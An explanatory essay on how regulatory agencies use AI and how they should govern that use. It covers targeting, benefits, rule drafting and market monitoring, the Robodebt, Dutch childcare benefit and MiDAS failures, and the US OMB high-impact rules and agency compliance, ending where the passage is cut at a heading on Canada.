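# How regulators should govern their own use of AI: safeguards, capacity and planning for more capable systems

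## What do regulators use AI for, and why does that need rules of its own?

The regulatory state is the part of government that sets rules for others and enforces them through agencies with legal powers, such as tax authorities, benefits offices, safety inspectorates and bank supervisors. These agencies do similar daily work. Officials find out what people and firms are doing, compare it with what the law requires, and then grant or refuse a licence, open an audit, stop a payment or impose a fine. They nearly always have more to examine than they have staff to examine it. Artificial intelligence (AI) appeals to regulators mostly because of this shortage. The shortage also explains some of the danger, since an agency without enough staff to do the work usually doesn't have enough to check what the AI does.

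### Kinds of system and kinds of decision

Predictive AI learns patterns from past cases and uses them to classify, score or forecast new ones. The Ministry for Regulation's *Responsible AI in Action* (2026), a guide for New Zealand's regulators, gives the example of a system that uses past compliance records to flag high-risk licence applications. Such a system reproduces the biases in its data. If inspectors spent ten years visiting one district more than the others, the records will show more violations there, and a tool trained on those records will recommend more inspections in that district.

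Generative AI produces new content, mostly text such as summaries, drafts and answers to questions. New Zealand's Department of Conservation, which decides what activities to permit on public conservation land, has used a generative assistant since June 2025. Advisers ask it a question in plain language, and it returns an answer with citations to statutory and policy documents that often run to hundreds of pages. Generative systems can produce fluent statements with no basis in fact, known as hallucinations, and advisers can use the citations to check for them.

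An AI agent carries out a task over many steps, using software tools, with little human direction. In late 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave all its employees access to agents for work that includes reviewing products before sale, monitoring them afterwards, and conducting inspections. Using the agents is optional.

Whatever the technology, it matters whether an official or the system makes the decision. In decision support, AI informs a decision that an official makes. An automated decision takes effect without an official judging the individual case. An FDA spokesperson, quoted in Tobacco Reporter's *FDA Deploys Agentic AI to Assist Regulatory Reviews*, described the agency's agents as a support tool and said that staff review and validate every output before it enters an official action. Other processes combine the two. Germany's Federal Statistical Office is developing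 a system to estimate what a draft law will cost those who must comply with it, according to the OECD's *AI in regulatory design and delivery*. AI will supply the figure when the predicted costs are low, and people will work out the estimate by hand when they are high.

The line between supporting a decision and making one is less firm in practice than in the definitions. A tool that ranks sites for inspection is called decision support because an official approves the list. But the ranking itself decides that the sites near the bottom get no visit, because nobody considers them one by one and chooses to leave them alone.

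### The main uses, and what a mistake costs

Choosing whom to inspect or audit is a natural first use of AI for regulators, because inspectors are scarce and agencies have years of past results to learn from. *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement* (Karanicolas, 2024) reports that a tool built by the US Environmental Protection Agency and the University of Chicago to pick facilities for inspection under a federal waste law improved the detection of violations by 47%. The figure is the agency's own and comes from a proof of concept, but it suggests how much regulators could gain. *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting* (Turow, 2026) describes an FDA pilot from May 2026 in which AI instead picks out low-risk facilities for a shortened, one-day inspection.

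If a targeting tool wrongly flags a site, an honest business loses a few days and the agency wastes a visit. If it wrongly passes over a site, a problem such as a leaking tank continues. Missing a bad site usually does more harm, and the agency may never learn of it, because it uses the same tool to choose where to inspect. When computing is cheap, agencies are tempted to check everyone instead of selecting targets. The US housing department planned to start using AI at the end of September 2026 to analyse every cheque its grant recipients write. *HUD eyes AI tool to review grant spending. Housing advocates have concerns* (Bracken, 2026) reported that housing and technology specialists worried about political misuse and the effect on small recipients.

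Mistakes in deciding claims and licences affect identifiable people. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (Brookings, 2026) counts about half of the AI uses that the US Social Security Administration reported for 2025 as supporting services and benefits processing. A wrong refusal can leave someone without income or care until an appeal is decided, while a wrong approval harms third parties, such as the neighbours of a plant that should not have been licensed.

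Much of an agency's work is reading reports, complaints and files. Inspectors at the watchdog office of the US Department of Veterans Affairs use a commercial chatbot to go through interview transcripts, documents and questionnaires (Graham, 2026, *VA watchdog uses AI to help compile healthcare facility audits*). Peru's water regulator generates inspection reports from tables its inspectors fill in, and specialists then validate the reports. In Italy's Lazio region, an OECD-supported project collected two million restaurant reviews from TripAdvisor. People labelled 5,000 of them for hygiene problems and food poisoning, and a model learned from those labels to find similar complaints in new reviews.

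Errors in AI reading are hard to notice, because a summary that leaves out the one alarming answer in a transcript looks just like a good summary. Turow recounts a scientific example from Steven Musser, a senior FDA official, in which a tool may report that 100 papers find a substance dangerous and three do not, without weighing the quality of the studies. FDA officials also say that the AI that redacts confidential business information from documents before their public release is 98% accurate. How good that is depends on whether the remaining 2% are needless redactions, which are a nuisance, or missed ones, which irreversibly disclose a company's trade secrets.

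A mistake in drafting a rule affects everyone the rule covers. At the US Department of Transportation, which writes the safety rules for aircraft, gas pipelines and freight trains with toxic cargo, an oversight can kill people. In December 2025 the department showed more than 100 of its staff how Google's Gemini model could write regulations. ProPublica reported that the presenter expected Gemini to do 80% to 90% of the work, and that the department's general counsel later told colleagues, "We want good enough." The sample from the demonstration resembled a notice of a proposed rule, but one staffer recalled that the text of the rule seemed to be missing.

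Errors introduced by AI can also lead courts to strike down a rule. US agencies must consider the relevant factors, explain their choices and respond to public comments, and Tech Policy Press argues that AI-generated rules may be especially prone to errors that courts will not accept. The concern extends to narrower uses, such as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's use of generative AI to analyse public comments on its proposals. In SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*, former federal officials warn that courts may overturn actions in which AI had a part.

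Regulators have to monitor markets continuously, often with too much data to check by hand. Denmark's product-safety authority built a tool that searches the web for dangerous goods on sale in 16 European countries. A system at Brazil's land transport agency takes in 15,000 entries a second on matters such as accidents, toll gates and speed cameras. The US Securities and Exchange Commission looks for insider trading by comparing the behaviour of traders who profited with that of traders who lost. Davis (2026) reports in *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* that other market regulators now use AI to monitor exposures and communications. False alarms put innocent traders or shopkeepers under suspicion, and these systems can also miss violations because the people being monitored adapt to avoid detection. Karanicolas relays the concern that a contractor or employee who knows which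 patterns trigger an alert could sell that knowledge.

### How much of it there is

The fullest count comes from the United States, where most federal agencies must publish an inventory of the AI systems they use. They reported 3,611 uses for 2025, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Brookings counts 41 reporting agencies and finds that the total was 69% higher than in 2024 and five times as high as in 2023, when only 21 agencies took part. Agencies classed 445 of the 2025 uses as high-impact AI, the federal term for AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights, safety or access to services. The Department of Veterans Affairs accounts for 215 of those.

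Government Executive reports a 105% increase in the number of uses because it starts from a 2024 tally of 1,757. Executive Gov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* gives a fuller 2024 count of about 2,133, which yields an increase of about 70%. Neither percentage measures how fast use itself grew. NASA went from 18 reported uses to 425, and its spokeswoman attributed the jump to a change in reporting that added research and development, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Without NASA, the government would still have added about 1,000 uses. Many of the listed uses were not fully deployed. Nearly 60% of those with a reported status were pilots or awaiting deployment, and about 9% of the whole list had already been retired.

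The list also leaves out a good deal. Under the White House budget office's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (OMB, 2026), the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies file no inventory, and other agencies omit national security systems and most basic research. Agencies report twenty common uses, such as summarising long reports and writing first drafts of documents, in a collective declaration unless they are high-impact. A chatbot that thousands of officials consult every day can therefore take up one line, the same as a trial in a single office. Brookings adds that the inventories miss any AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting initiative.

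The inventory shows fairly well how widely AI has spread across agencies, but it is a poor guide to how many decisions AI affects, partly because agencies classify their own systems. For 110 uses that the rules presume to be high-impact, the agency concluded that they were not. Many agencies gave the reason that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that this can be very hard to determine, and that it is much easier to establish whether AI is part of the process at all. She seems right, because an official who sees a risk score before deciding can nearly always call it one factor among several. Compliance is also patchy. *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) finds that the Department of Homeland Security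 fell short of even minimal transparency standards. *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the tax agency had not yet assessed the risks of some of its hundreds of AI uses.

### What sets an agency apart from a firm

A bank, an insurer and a tax authority may all buy the same fraud-scoring software. The case for giving the tax authority rules of its own rests on what it can do with the score.

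Regulators can compel people and companies to comply. A false fraud score in a shop can block a customer's purchase, but at a tax authority it can lead to a legally enforceable demand for money. Regulators can also require information. Companies that want to sell a drug must give the FDA their confidential data, and the FDA may not use one company's application in reviewing another's. Turow points out that a tool able to search across all submissions could erode this separation in ways that are hard to detect.

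People also cannot switch to another regulator. A customer who distrusts an insurer's algorithm can, at least in principle, try another insurer, and a firm with a bad tool will eventually lose some business, which provides a weak check. An agency with a bad tool still deals with the same people as before, and its accounts may show no sign of the problem.

Legislatures give agencies' powers to particular officials for particular purposes, which is why the Ministry for Regulation insists that the legally authorised decision-maker stays accountable, and that accountability never passes to the tool or its vendor. The legal scholars Ryan Calo and Danielle Keats Citron, as Karanicolas reports, go further. They argue that agencies exist partly because legislatures lack the expertise to regulate complicated things themselves. If an agency in effect hands enforcement to a contractor's software, Congress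 could just as well hire the contractor, and it is hard to explain what the agency is for.

Regulators are also legally expected to give reasons for their decisions, whereas a firm can often turn a customer away without explaining itself. A US court can set aside an agency's action as "arbitrary" or "capricious", and due process calls for an impartial decision-maker, notice, reasons and a chance to be heard. In New Zealand, people can use the Official Information Act to ask how an agency reached a decision about them, including one that AI influenced. An official who cannot explain why a system gave a case a particular score will struggle to meet any of these duties.

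Finally, an agency often judges its own conduct. It decides whether its tool counts as high-impact. Under the OMB guidance, its chief AI officer may waive required safeguards after finding in writing that they would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. In many systems, the first appeal against an agency's decision goes back to the agency. Unlike a firm, which may have to answer to a regulator for misusing AI, a regulator may not have to answer to anyone else until somebody sues.

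Some firms, though, have customers who are nearly as captive as taxpayers, and some agencies do little that is coercive. The differences between firms and agencies also don't show that agencies need a great deal of procedure. The Federal Reserve is among the most trusted federal agencies although its procedures are fairly light, as Karanicolas notes, and a safeguard that keeps a good targeting tool out of use also harms people, at the sites that go uninspected as a result. The Ministry for Regulation sensibly tells regulators to compare the risk of a tool's failure with the risks of their current approach. The differences do support rules built around compulsion, reasons and outside checks, which firms don't particularly need in ordinary quality control.

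### An invented inspectorate

An error rate means little without the number of cases it applies to, so this section uses a hypothetical inspectorate as an example. It licenses 100,000 sites, such as workshops, commercial kitchens and small chemical plants. It has the staff for 4,000 inspections a year and decides 10,000 licence applications and renewals a year. Its officers can enter a site, fine the operator and suspend the licence. A predictive tool ranks the sites for inspection. A generative tool reads each licence file and recommends approval or refusal, and an official signs every decision.

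## What went wrong when agencies automated decisions about people?

Agencies in Australia, the Netherlands and the US state of Michigan have each used software to help reclaim public benefits from people, and in each place at least tens of thousands of the demands for repayment were wrong or unlawful. Courts, auditors and inquiries later examined the records, so we know a good deal about what the software and the officials involved did. Because these cases are notorious failures, we can't use them to estimate how often automation fails. They are more useful for seeing how bad decisions get past the people whose job is to stop them.

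### Robodebt

Australia applies the income test for its main working-age benefits each fortnight, so a person with irregular work can be entitled to a different amount each time. Recipients report their fortnightly earnings to Centrelink, the benefits office, then part of the Department of Human Services. The department had long compared these reports with the annual earnings that employers declare to the tax office. When the two didn't match, a compliance officer checked the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Officers handled about 20,000 such files a year.

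Robodebt, the popular name for the scheme that took over this work in July 2015, was meant to go much faster. The proposal put to ministers projected 866,857 interventions and savings of about A$1 billion, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a federal investigation of six people involved. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), which approved a first settlement with the victims, gives the steps:

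1. The software took a person's earnings from the tax office and spread them evenly over the fortnights under review.
2. It compared each averaged amount with what the person had reported for that fortnight.
3. If the comparison pointed to an overpayment, the department automatically sent a letter asking the person to confirm or update their income.
4. If the person did not explain the difference by the deadline, with payslips or bank statements for example, the department treated the averaged amounts as their real income.
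5. The department then sent a notice of debt. It could take the money from tax refunds or bank accounts, and add a penalty.

Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in a year, all of it in the first six months, at A$2,000 a fortnight. They claim nothing while they are working. For the remaining 13 fortnights they earn nothing, correctly report nothing, and receive a benefit of A$500 a fortnight, or A$6,500 in total. To keep the sums simple, let the benefit fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 in a fortnight. (The real tests were more complicated.)

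The person earned nothing in each benefit fortnight, so they are entitled to the full A$500 and owe nothing. But if the software spreads the A$26,000 over the whole year, they appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight. On that basis, each benefit payment should have been A$450 lower (half of A$900). Over 13 fortnights the apparent debt is A$5,850, or 90% of what they received. The working months don't offset this debt, because the person claimed no benefit in them.

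Every number used in this calculation is accurate, but it is a mistake to think that a yearly total shows what someone earned in a particular fortnight.

By the time the scheme ended in November 2019, the government had unlawfully asserted debts of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people, and had recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. Some of these people had been overpaid and did owe part of the money, even though the agency had calculated their debts unlawfully. The agency could not identify them by averaging.

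In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned officials that averaging might not be consistent with the law. A brief to the minister in February 2015 mentioned the need for new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next month did not mention averaging and stated that no legislation was required. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a general manager at Human Services had intentionally misled colleagues at Social Services about this, and that a deputy secretary at Social Services had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, an outside watchdog, in 2017. The Ombudsman reported that April that the scheme complied with the law, and the scheme continued.

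The commission cleared the other four people, including the minister, Scott Morrison. It thought he could rely on his department's advice, whereas the earlier Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) had concluded that he should have asked why the legal warning had disappeared. The later commission also accepted that some officials sincerely saw nothing new in the scheme, because compliance officers had sometimes used averaging as a last resort. Those officials were mistaken, because compliance officers had used averaging after making inquiries, while Robodebt applied it automatically to anyone who failed to answer a letter satisfactorily.

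People who appealed often won. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal rejected averaging in about 29 decisions up to May 2017, but the government neither changed its practice nor appealed to a court, whose ruling could have settled the question for everyone. Peter Whiteford, a social policy academic, also warned about averaging in 2017. In the ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, he recalls thinking, "they can't possibly have done that". The government conceded the point only in November 2019, in a test case.

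The government then cancelled the debts, promised to refund what it had collected, and paid A$112 million under the 2021 settlement. Documents uncovered by the Royal Commission led to a second settlement, which the Federal Court of Australia approved in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). It provides up to A$548.5 million more, including A$475 million in compensation. Relatives of people who died partly because of a Robodebt can claim if they suffered psychiatric illness as a result. About 125,000 people have registered, according to SBS. Services Australia expects fixed payments of A$1,000 or A$1,750 each to be made between October 2026 and March 2027, and individually assessed payments to start in mid-2028 (*New robodebt class action settlement*). The government had expected the scheme to save about A$1 billion, but has committed to returning everything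 it collected and paying up to A$660 million more.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefit in advance, based on parents' expected income and hours of care, and settles the account after the year ends. Parents must pay part of the childcare bill themselves. For years, the authority withdrew the entire year's benefit from parents who could not prove they had paid their whole share, so a shortfall of €100 could lead to a demand for €10,000. The authority also labelled many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, and then refused them a normal repayment plan.

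The authority used AI at an earlier stage, to select applications for review. From 2013, a model trained on correct and incorrect past applications gave new ones a risk score, and staff examined those with the highest scores. For part of that time, the score depended partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch national, which the Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 to be discriminatory. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reported that officials who received a high-scoring case got no explanation of the score.

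This was decision support, since an official decided each case. The model accounts for only some of the harm. Many parents came under suspicion because a fraud team was investigating their childminding agency. The debts were ruinous because of the recovery rule, which would have been just as harsh if officials had picked the files by hand.

A lawyer for some of the parents, Eva González Pérez, began challenging the authority in 2014. In March 2017 one of the authority's legal advisers wrote that it had acted wrongly in a group of these cases and should compensate the parents. Managers set the memo aside, and it became public only in 2020. The National Ombudsman criticised the authority in August 2017, and journalists and members of parliament kept asking questions. Parents got little help from the courts for most of this period, because the country's highest administrative court upheld the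 all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee concluded in *Unprecedented Injustice* that the authority's practice had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The committee blamed parliament and the courts as well as ministers, and the government resigned the following month.

The redress scheme covers cases going back to 2005 and has cost several billion euros. By 2025 it had recognised roughly 40,000 parents as victims, each entitled to at least €30,000. Many of these parents were still waiting for a decision on their further losses.

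### MiDAS

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency had software decide that people had committed fraud. It paid $47 million for the software, called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). Around the same time, the agency cut about a third of its staff.

In 2019, a federal appeals court summarized the plaintiffs' account of how the system worked. The software looked for discrepancies between a person's claims and their employer's wage records, sometimes by spreading a quarter's wages evenly over its weeks. Robodebt made the same error over a longer period. The agency then sent the person a questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer used. If they did not reply within ten days, the system automatically found that they had committed fraud. The penalty could be four times the supposed overpayment, plus interest, and the agency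 could take it from wages and tax refunds. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports from agency records that, because of a fault in how the system imported data, it often accused people without all the information it needed.

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported the best-known figure, that 93% of the fraud findings reviewed by the state were wrong, but that review covered only some of the 53,633 cases that MiDAS flagged. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), said that it was reversing about 47.5% of findings in a separate review of about 28,000. When it finished that August, it had reversed about 44,000 of some 62,800 findings. The findings were wrong in 85% of the cases that the software decided alone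 and in 44% of those where staff had some part. Human involvement seems to have helped, although the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, and an error rate of 44% is still appalling. Staff may have missed some errors because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

The state auditor found that only 8% of appealed fraud findings were upheld, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). But the auditor also found that the agency had not given people proper notice, so many missed the deadline to appeal. Local television had been reporting on the false accusations for about a year by then. In autumn 2015, the agency said that employees would start double-checking the system's findings, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment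 agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). It later refunded about $21 million. In 2022, after Michigan's supreme court ruled that the victims could seek damages from the state, it settled a class action for another $20 million.

### Which failures were technical?

The averaging, the faulty data import and the use of nationality in a risk score were technical failures, in that a competent analyst with access to the system could have found them. Nearly everything else that went wrong resulted from officials' choices. The National Anti-Corruption Commission lists what contributed to the deception over Robodebt in 2015: compliance staff who were profoundly ignorant of social security law, a failure to involve the department's lawyers properly, an unrealistic timetable, and unreasonable pressure from a senior official to deliver.

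In all three places the agency also made the accused person supply the proof, which affected what happened when nobody replied. People fail to answer official letters when they have moved, are ill, or can't get payslips from an employer they left years ago. Under Robodebt their silence counted as evidence of a debt, and under MiDAS it counted as evidence of fraud. Australian officials drew a similar inference when they added penalties. Extracts from the Royal Commission's report published by Self-Employed Australia describe an assumption that anyone with a debt calculated by averaging income must have failed to report a change in income. The department was using the calculation, which was weak evidence of a debt, as evidence of misconduct too.

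Legal checks would have stopped Robodebt if officials had respected them. They might not have been enough in the Dutch case, where judges upheld the harmful rule for years. A lawful rule can still be cruel, and software lets an agency apply it to more people before anyone objects.

Losing experienced staff also did less obvious harm, because a compliance officer who telephones an employer to gather evidence is likely to notice when the same innocent explanation keeps coming up. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that Services Australia, the department's successor, consult frontline staff when it designs programmes and give them a proper way to report problems. It also recommended a system for bringing significant tribunal decisions to the attention of senior officials. Both recommendations address a weakness seen in Australia and Michigan, where appeals corrected individual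 cases but the rules that had produced them stayed in use and produced more.

### Were these systems too crude to matter now?

Robodebt mostly used simple division. One could reasonably object that it therefore has little to do with modern AI, and that a current model, given a person's payslips, would immediately detect that they had worked for only half the year.

A better system would probably not make the averaging error, and it could help people assemble their evidence. But Robodebt saved labour because the department no longer had to obtain payslips. A more capable model working from the same annual total would still have to guess the fortnightly amounts, though its guesses might be better. In its 2021 declaration, the court held that an averaged debt was invalid without evidence that the person had probably earned at a steady rate, or other evidence supporting that assumption. The declaration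 leaves open whether a good statistical estimate could ever count as such evidence.

The objection is weaker for the Dutch model, which learned from past cases much as many current tools do. Crude systems also have the advantage that outsiders can check them. Anyone who knew Robodebt's averaging rule could find the error by hand. An error in a large model may show up only as a pattern across thousands of cases, and each person affected sees only their own case.

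| Cause | Where it occurred | Would it persist with an accurate model? |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged income treated as actual income | Australia, Michigan | Mostly not, if the agency collects the right data |
| Missing or badly imported data | Michigan | Yes, because a good model can still receive bad data |
| Nationality used to score risk | Netherlands | Possibly, since a model can be accurate overall and unfair to a group |
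| No legal basis for the decision | Australia | Yes |
| Burden of proof on the person | All three | Yes, though it would hurt fewer innocent people |
| Repayments or penalties out of proportion | Netherlands, Michigan | Yes |
| Internal warnings suppressed or ignored | Australia, Netherlands | Yes |
| Appeals that came too late or changed nothing | All three | Yes |

Greater accuracy would still have spared many people. Robodebt would have been a much smaller disaster if it had wrongly accused 4,000 people instead of hundreds of thousands. But greater accuracy does little for the people who are still wrongly judged, and it may make their position worse. Suppose the generative tool at the invented inspectorate handles 10,000 licence files a year and gives the right recommendation on 98% of them, leaving 200 errors. Raising accuracy to 99.5% would cut the errors to 50, which is well worth doing.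 Yet an operator who is wrongly refused a licence would then have to persuade officials who have seen the tool be right 199 times out of 200, and who may have lost the habit of reading the file.

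## What do current rules require, and do agencies comply?

All three of those systems started before governments had written many rules for their own use of AI. Several governments now have such rules, and each has had to decide which tools need safeguards, since a low-risk tool like a spelling checker doesn't need an impact assessment (a written analysis, made before use, of whom a system could harm and how to limit the harm). American agencies mostly judge this for themselves, Canadian agencies fill in a questionnaire that produces a score, and European agencies will have to check whether their use is on a list in the law. Nearly all the evidence on compliance in this section comes from the United States.

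### The American memorandum

The main US rule is M-25-21, an April 2025 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) titled *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. It binds executive departments and independent regulatory agencies, but doesn't cover national security systems. The memorandum doesn't apply when an agency examines a company's AI to see whether it breaks the law, but it does apply if the agency uses that AI to investigate someone else.

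The memorandum also excludes software that only follows rules written by people. Robodebt's averaging was such a rule, so these safeguards would probably not apply to a similar scheme in an American agency.

An agency classes a use of AI as high-impact if the output serves as a principal basis for a decision or action that has a legal, material, binding or significant effect on interests such as rights, safety or access to services. Effects on companies count as well as effects on people. OMB also lists 15 kinds of use that it presumes are high-impact, including the safety of hazardous chemicals, risk scores in law enforcement, eligibility for benefits, detection of fraud against government services, and federal hiring. An official who thinks a listed use doesn't meet the definition must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, who can disagree. The agency must publish a summary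 of each such finding.

For every high-impact use, the agency has seven duties:

1. **Test the system before deployment**, in a way that reflects the results it expects in real use. If a vendor won't open up its model, the agency has to test from outside, for instance by sending queries and examining the answers.
2. **Write an impact assessment.** It covers the purpose, the expected benefit compared with the existing process, the quality of the data, the possible effects on privacy and civil rights, and the cost. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews it, and the official who accepts the risk signs it.
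3. **Monitor the system in use**, to catch unforeseen harms and drift, which is a change in accuracy over time because the world, the data or the model has changed.
4. **Train the operators** on that particular system, and assess them.
5. **Provide human oversight** suited to the use and, when practicable, a fail-safe. OMB accepts that nobody can approve each action of a safety mechanism that has to act at once.
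6. **Offer a timely human review and a chance to appeal**, when appropriate. An existing appeals process will do.
7. **Invite feedback** from users and the public, where appropriate, and use it.

These duties are sensible, and the first two are aimed at the kind of technical fault that went unnoticed in Michigan. But they contain many qualifiers, such as "where feasible" and "when appropriate", and the agency decides what is feasible. The "independent" reviewer also works for the agency. In Australia, officials in the responsible departments gave warnings, but their superiors suppressed them.

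M-25-21 replaced the Biden administration's OMB memorandum, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The older memorandum required agencies to notify people when the use of AI led to an adverse decision about them, such as a refusal of benefits, and to let people choose a human alternative where practicable, except in work such as fraud detection. Neither duty is among the seven. A person may therefore have a right to appeal an AI-assisted decision without knowing that AI was used. On privacy, GAO (2026), the audit office of the US Congress, found that OMB's guidance did not fully address eight of ten challenges that experts had identified.

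An agency can lawfully avoid the seven duties through a waiver or a pilot exemption. The chief AI officer can waive any of the duties for a particular system, on the grounds of overall risk or critical operations described earlier, but cannot delegate that power. The officer must tell OMB within 30 days, renew the waiver every year and publish a summary. A pilot is exempt if it is limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer has certified it, though the agency should still apply the safeguards where practicable.

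Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they were carrying out the seven practices. If a high-impact use does not comply, the agency must safely stop using the AI.

### The words "principal basis"

An agency owes none of the seven duties if it decides at the first step that its tool is not a principal basis for any decision or action.

The 2024 memorandum also used the phrase "principal basis" to define AI that affects rights, but it applied a looser test to its list of presumed uses, which counted if the AI would "control or significantly influence" the outcome. Under the 2025 memorandum, M-25-21, a listed use counts only if the AI is a principal basis for a decision. The 2025 list also omits choosing who faces a financial audit, which the 2024 list included. A tool that selects taxpayers for audit can still meet the general definition. But if the tool fits no other heading on the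 list, an agency that thinks it doesn't meet the definition need not send its chief AI officer an explanation.

Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories by agency and name. Of those that agencies had flagged in 2024 as affecting rights or safety, 175 kept a high-impact label and 32 lost it. The 32 include nine law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice, and some of the 32 use machine learning to sort threats at FBI field offices. For more than half of the 32, the agency's reason was that the output was not the principal basis for a decision. Eight uses that had not been flagged in 2024 gained the high-impact label. The new wording kept many uses in the high-impact category but removed some tools that most people would expect to find there.

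Offices also differ in how they read OMB's phrase "a principal basis", which allows for more than one. Brookings found that, within Homeland Security, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) marked uses as not high-impact when their output was not "the principal basis" for a decision. Customs and Border Protection, whose reading is closer to OMB's text, marked such uses as high-impact while noting that the output was not the sole basis.

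In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) published a detailed interpretation of the high-impact standard for hiring. OPM had concluded that agencies were being "overly cautious" about the standard, according to its *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, while filling a federal job took 87 days on average. OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026) advises that AI output is generally not a principal basis for a decision when an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the logic and adopts the result. Under this interpretation, agencies can usually use AI to screen résumés, summarise candidates and even score them without taking on the seven duties. OPM consulted OMB, but OPM's views are not official OMB determinations.

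Under OPM's test, whether a use of AI is high-impact depends on what in fact justifies the decision, whatever the formal procedure. A use is high-impact if officials approve the AI's output without looking at the underlying record, even though a person signs the decision, or if they reject an applicant for reasons that merely restate the AI's. In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a non-profit, welcomed the memo's clear instructions but objected that a tool can strongly influence who gets a job and still escape the safeguards.

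OPM's approach is also partly circular. Whether a tool is exempt depends on how carefully officials check it, but the duties to train those officials and monitor the tool in use apply only if it is not exempt. OPM partly covers the gap by asking for sampling and quality checks on résumé screening. In its model paperwork, it also says that an agency should revisit its finding if audits show that the review isn't working, but this helps only if the agency does audits.

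By OPM's reasoning, the invented inspectorate's licensing tool is not high-impact if the official who signs reads the file and reaches an independent view. If that takes an hour for each of the year's 10,000 files, the reading alone would occupy about six full-time officials, which is much of the labour the inspectorate bought the tool to save. If the officials start to skim, the tool becomes high-impact even though no one has changed it or filed any paperwork.

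The tool that ranks sites is easier to classify. Most of the sites it leaves unvisited get no independent review that could justify the choice. OMB notes that risk can arise when an AI application "silently declines to take an action". Classified honestly, the ranking tool would be high-impact, at least where a missed violation could injure someone.

### What agencies have done

Brookings found that more than 85% of agencies' deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required risk information in the 2025 inventories. This is a bad figure, but it measures paperwork, and a blank field could mean either that an agency had not tested a tool or that it had tested the tool and not reported it. The timing also makes the figure look somewhat worse than it was, because OMB told agencies to publish their inventories by 28 January 2026, more than two months before the deadline for the safeguards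 themselves. OMB had also told agencies to update the inventories as they came into compliance, so the blanks should have been filled in by April.

The Department of Homeland Security is the best-documented case. In January 2026 it listed 51 active high-impact uses and another 46 that it had presumed high-impact but decided were not, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). One of the 51 was Mobile Fortify, an app that compares faces and fingerprints with government records. Agents had been using it since May 2025, but ICE had not finished the impact assessment and had no fail-safe or way for people to appeal.

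The department posted its update in July, more than three months after the deadline. It had filled in most of the missing fields, FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reported, and it had also changed the status of several tools:

- Customs and Border Protection downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers, gave no reason, and deleted the safeguards it had previously described.
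- ICE moved a licence-plate reader back to "pilot", although the department said the tool had been operational since September 2025. ICE also removed the entries on safeguards, all of which had read "in-progress".
- ICE disclosed that a translation tool for immigration interviews had been running since June 2025. The January inventory had listed it as not yet deployed.
- The Transportation Security Administration raised a screening tool to high-impact and described its safeguards, but said that an appeal process was not applicable.
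- ICE retired a tool that scored how likely immigrants were to abscond, which it had used since 2019, and another that screened résumés.

Some of this may be the rule working as OMB intended. An agency is supposed to stop using a tool it can't make comply, and the department dropped two controversial ones. It didn't say why, so we can't tell whether the deadline was a factor. The handling of the licence-plate reader is harder to defend, because if an agency can relabel an operational tool as a pilot after the deadline, it can use the pilot exemption for any tool that isn't ready. As Anex-Ries pointed out, the update also doesn't show whether high-impact tools ran without safeguards between April and July.

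Public inventories can omit AI tools that agencies use. *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance* (Mackler, 2026) reports that ICE was running roughly 42 AI tools in May 2024, when the public inventory listed 23, according to records released after a lawsuit. These records predate M-25-21, but agencies already had to publish inventories. Some of the omissions may have been lawful, since agencies can withhold sensitive entries. They may not withhold an entry to hide inefficiency or avoid embarrassment, but the department itself decides what is sensitive. The same records show 62 active systems at Customs and Border Protection, compared with about 60 on its public list now, so a large gap isn't inevitable.

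### Canada scores the impact

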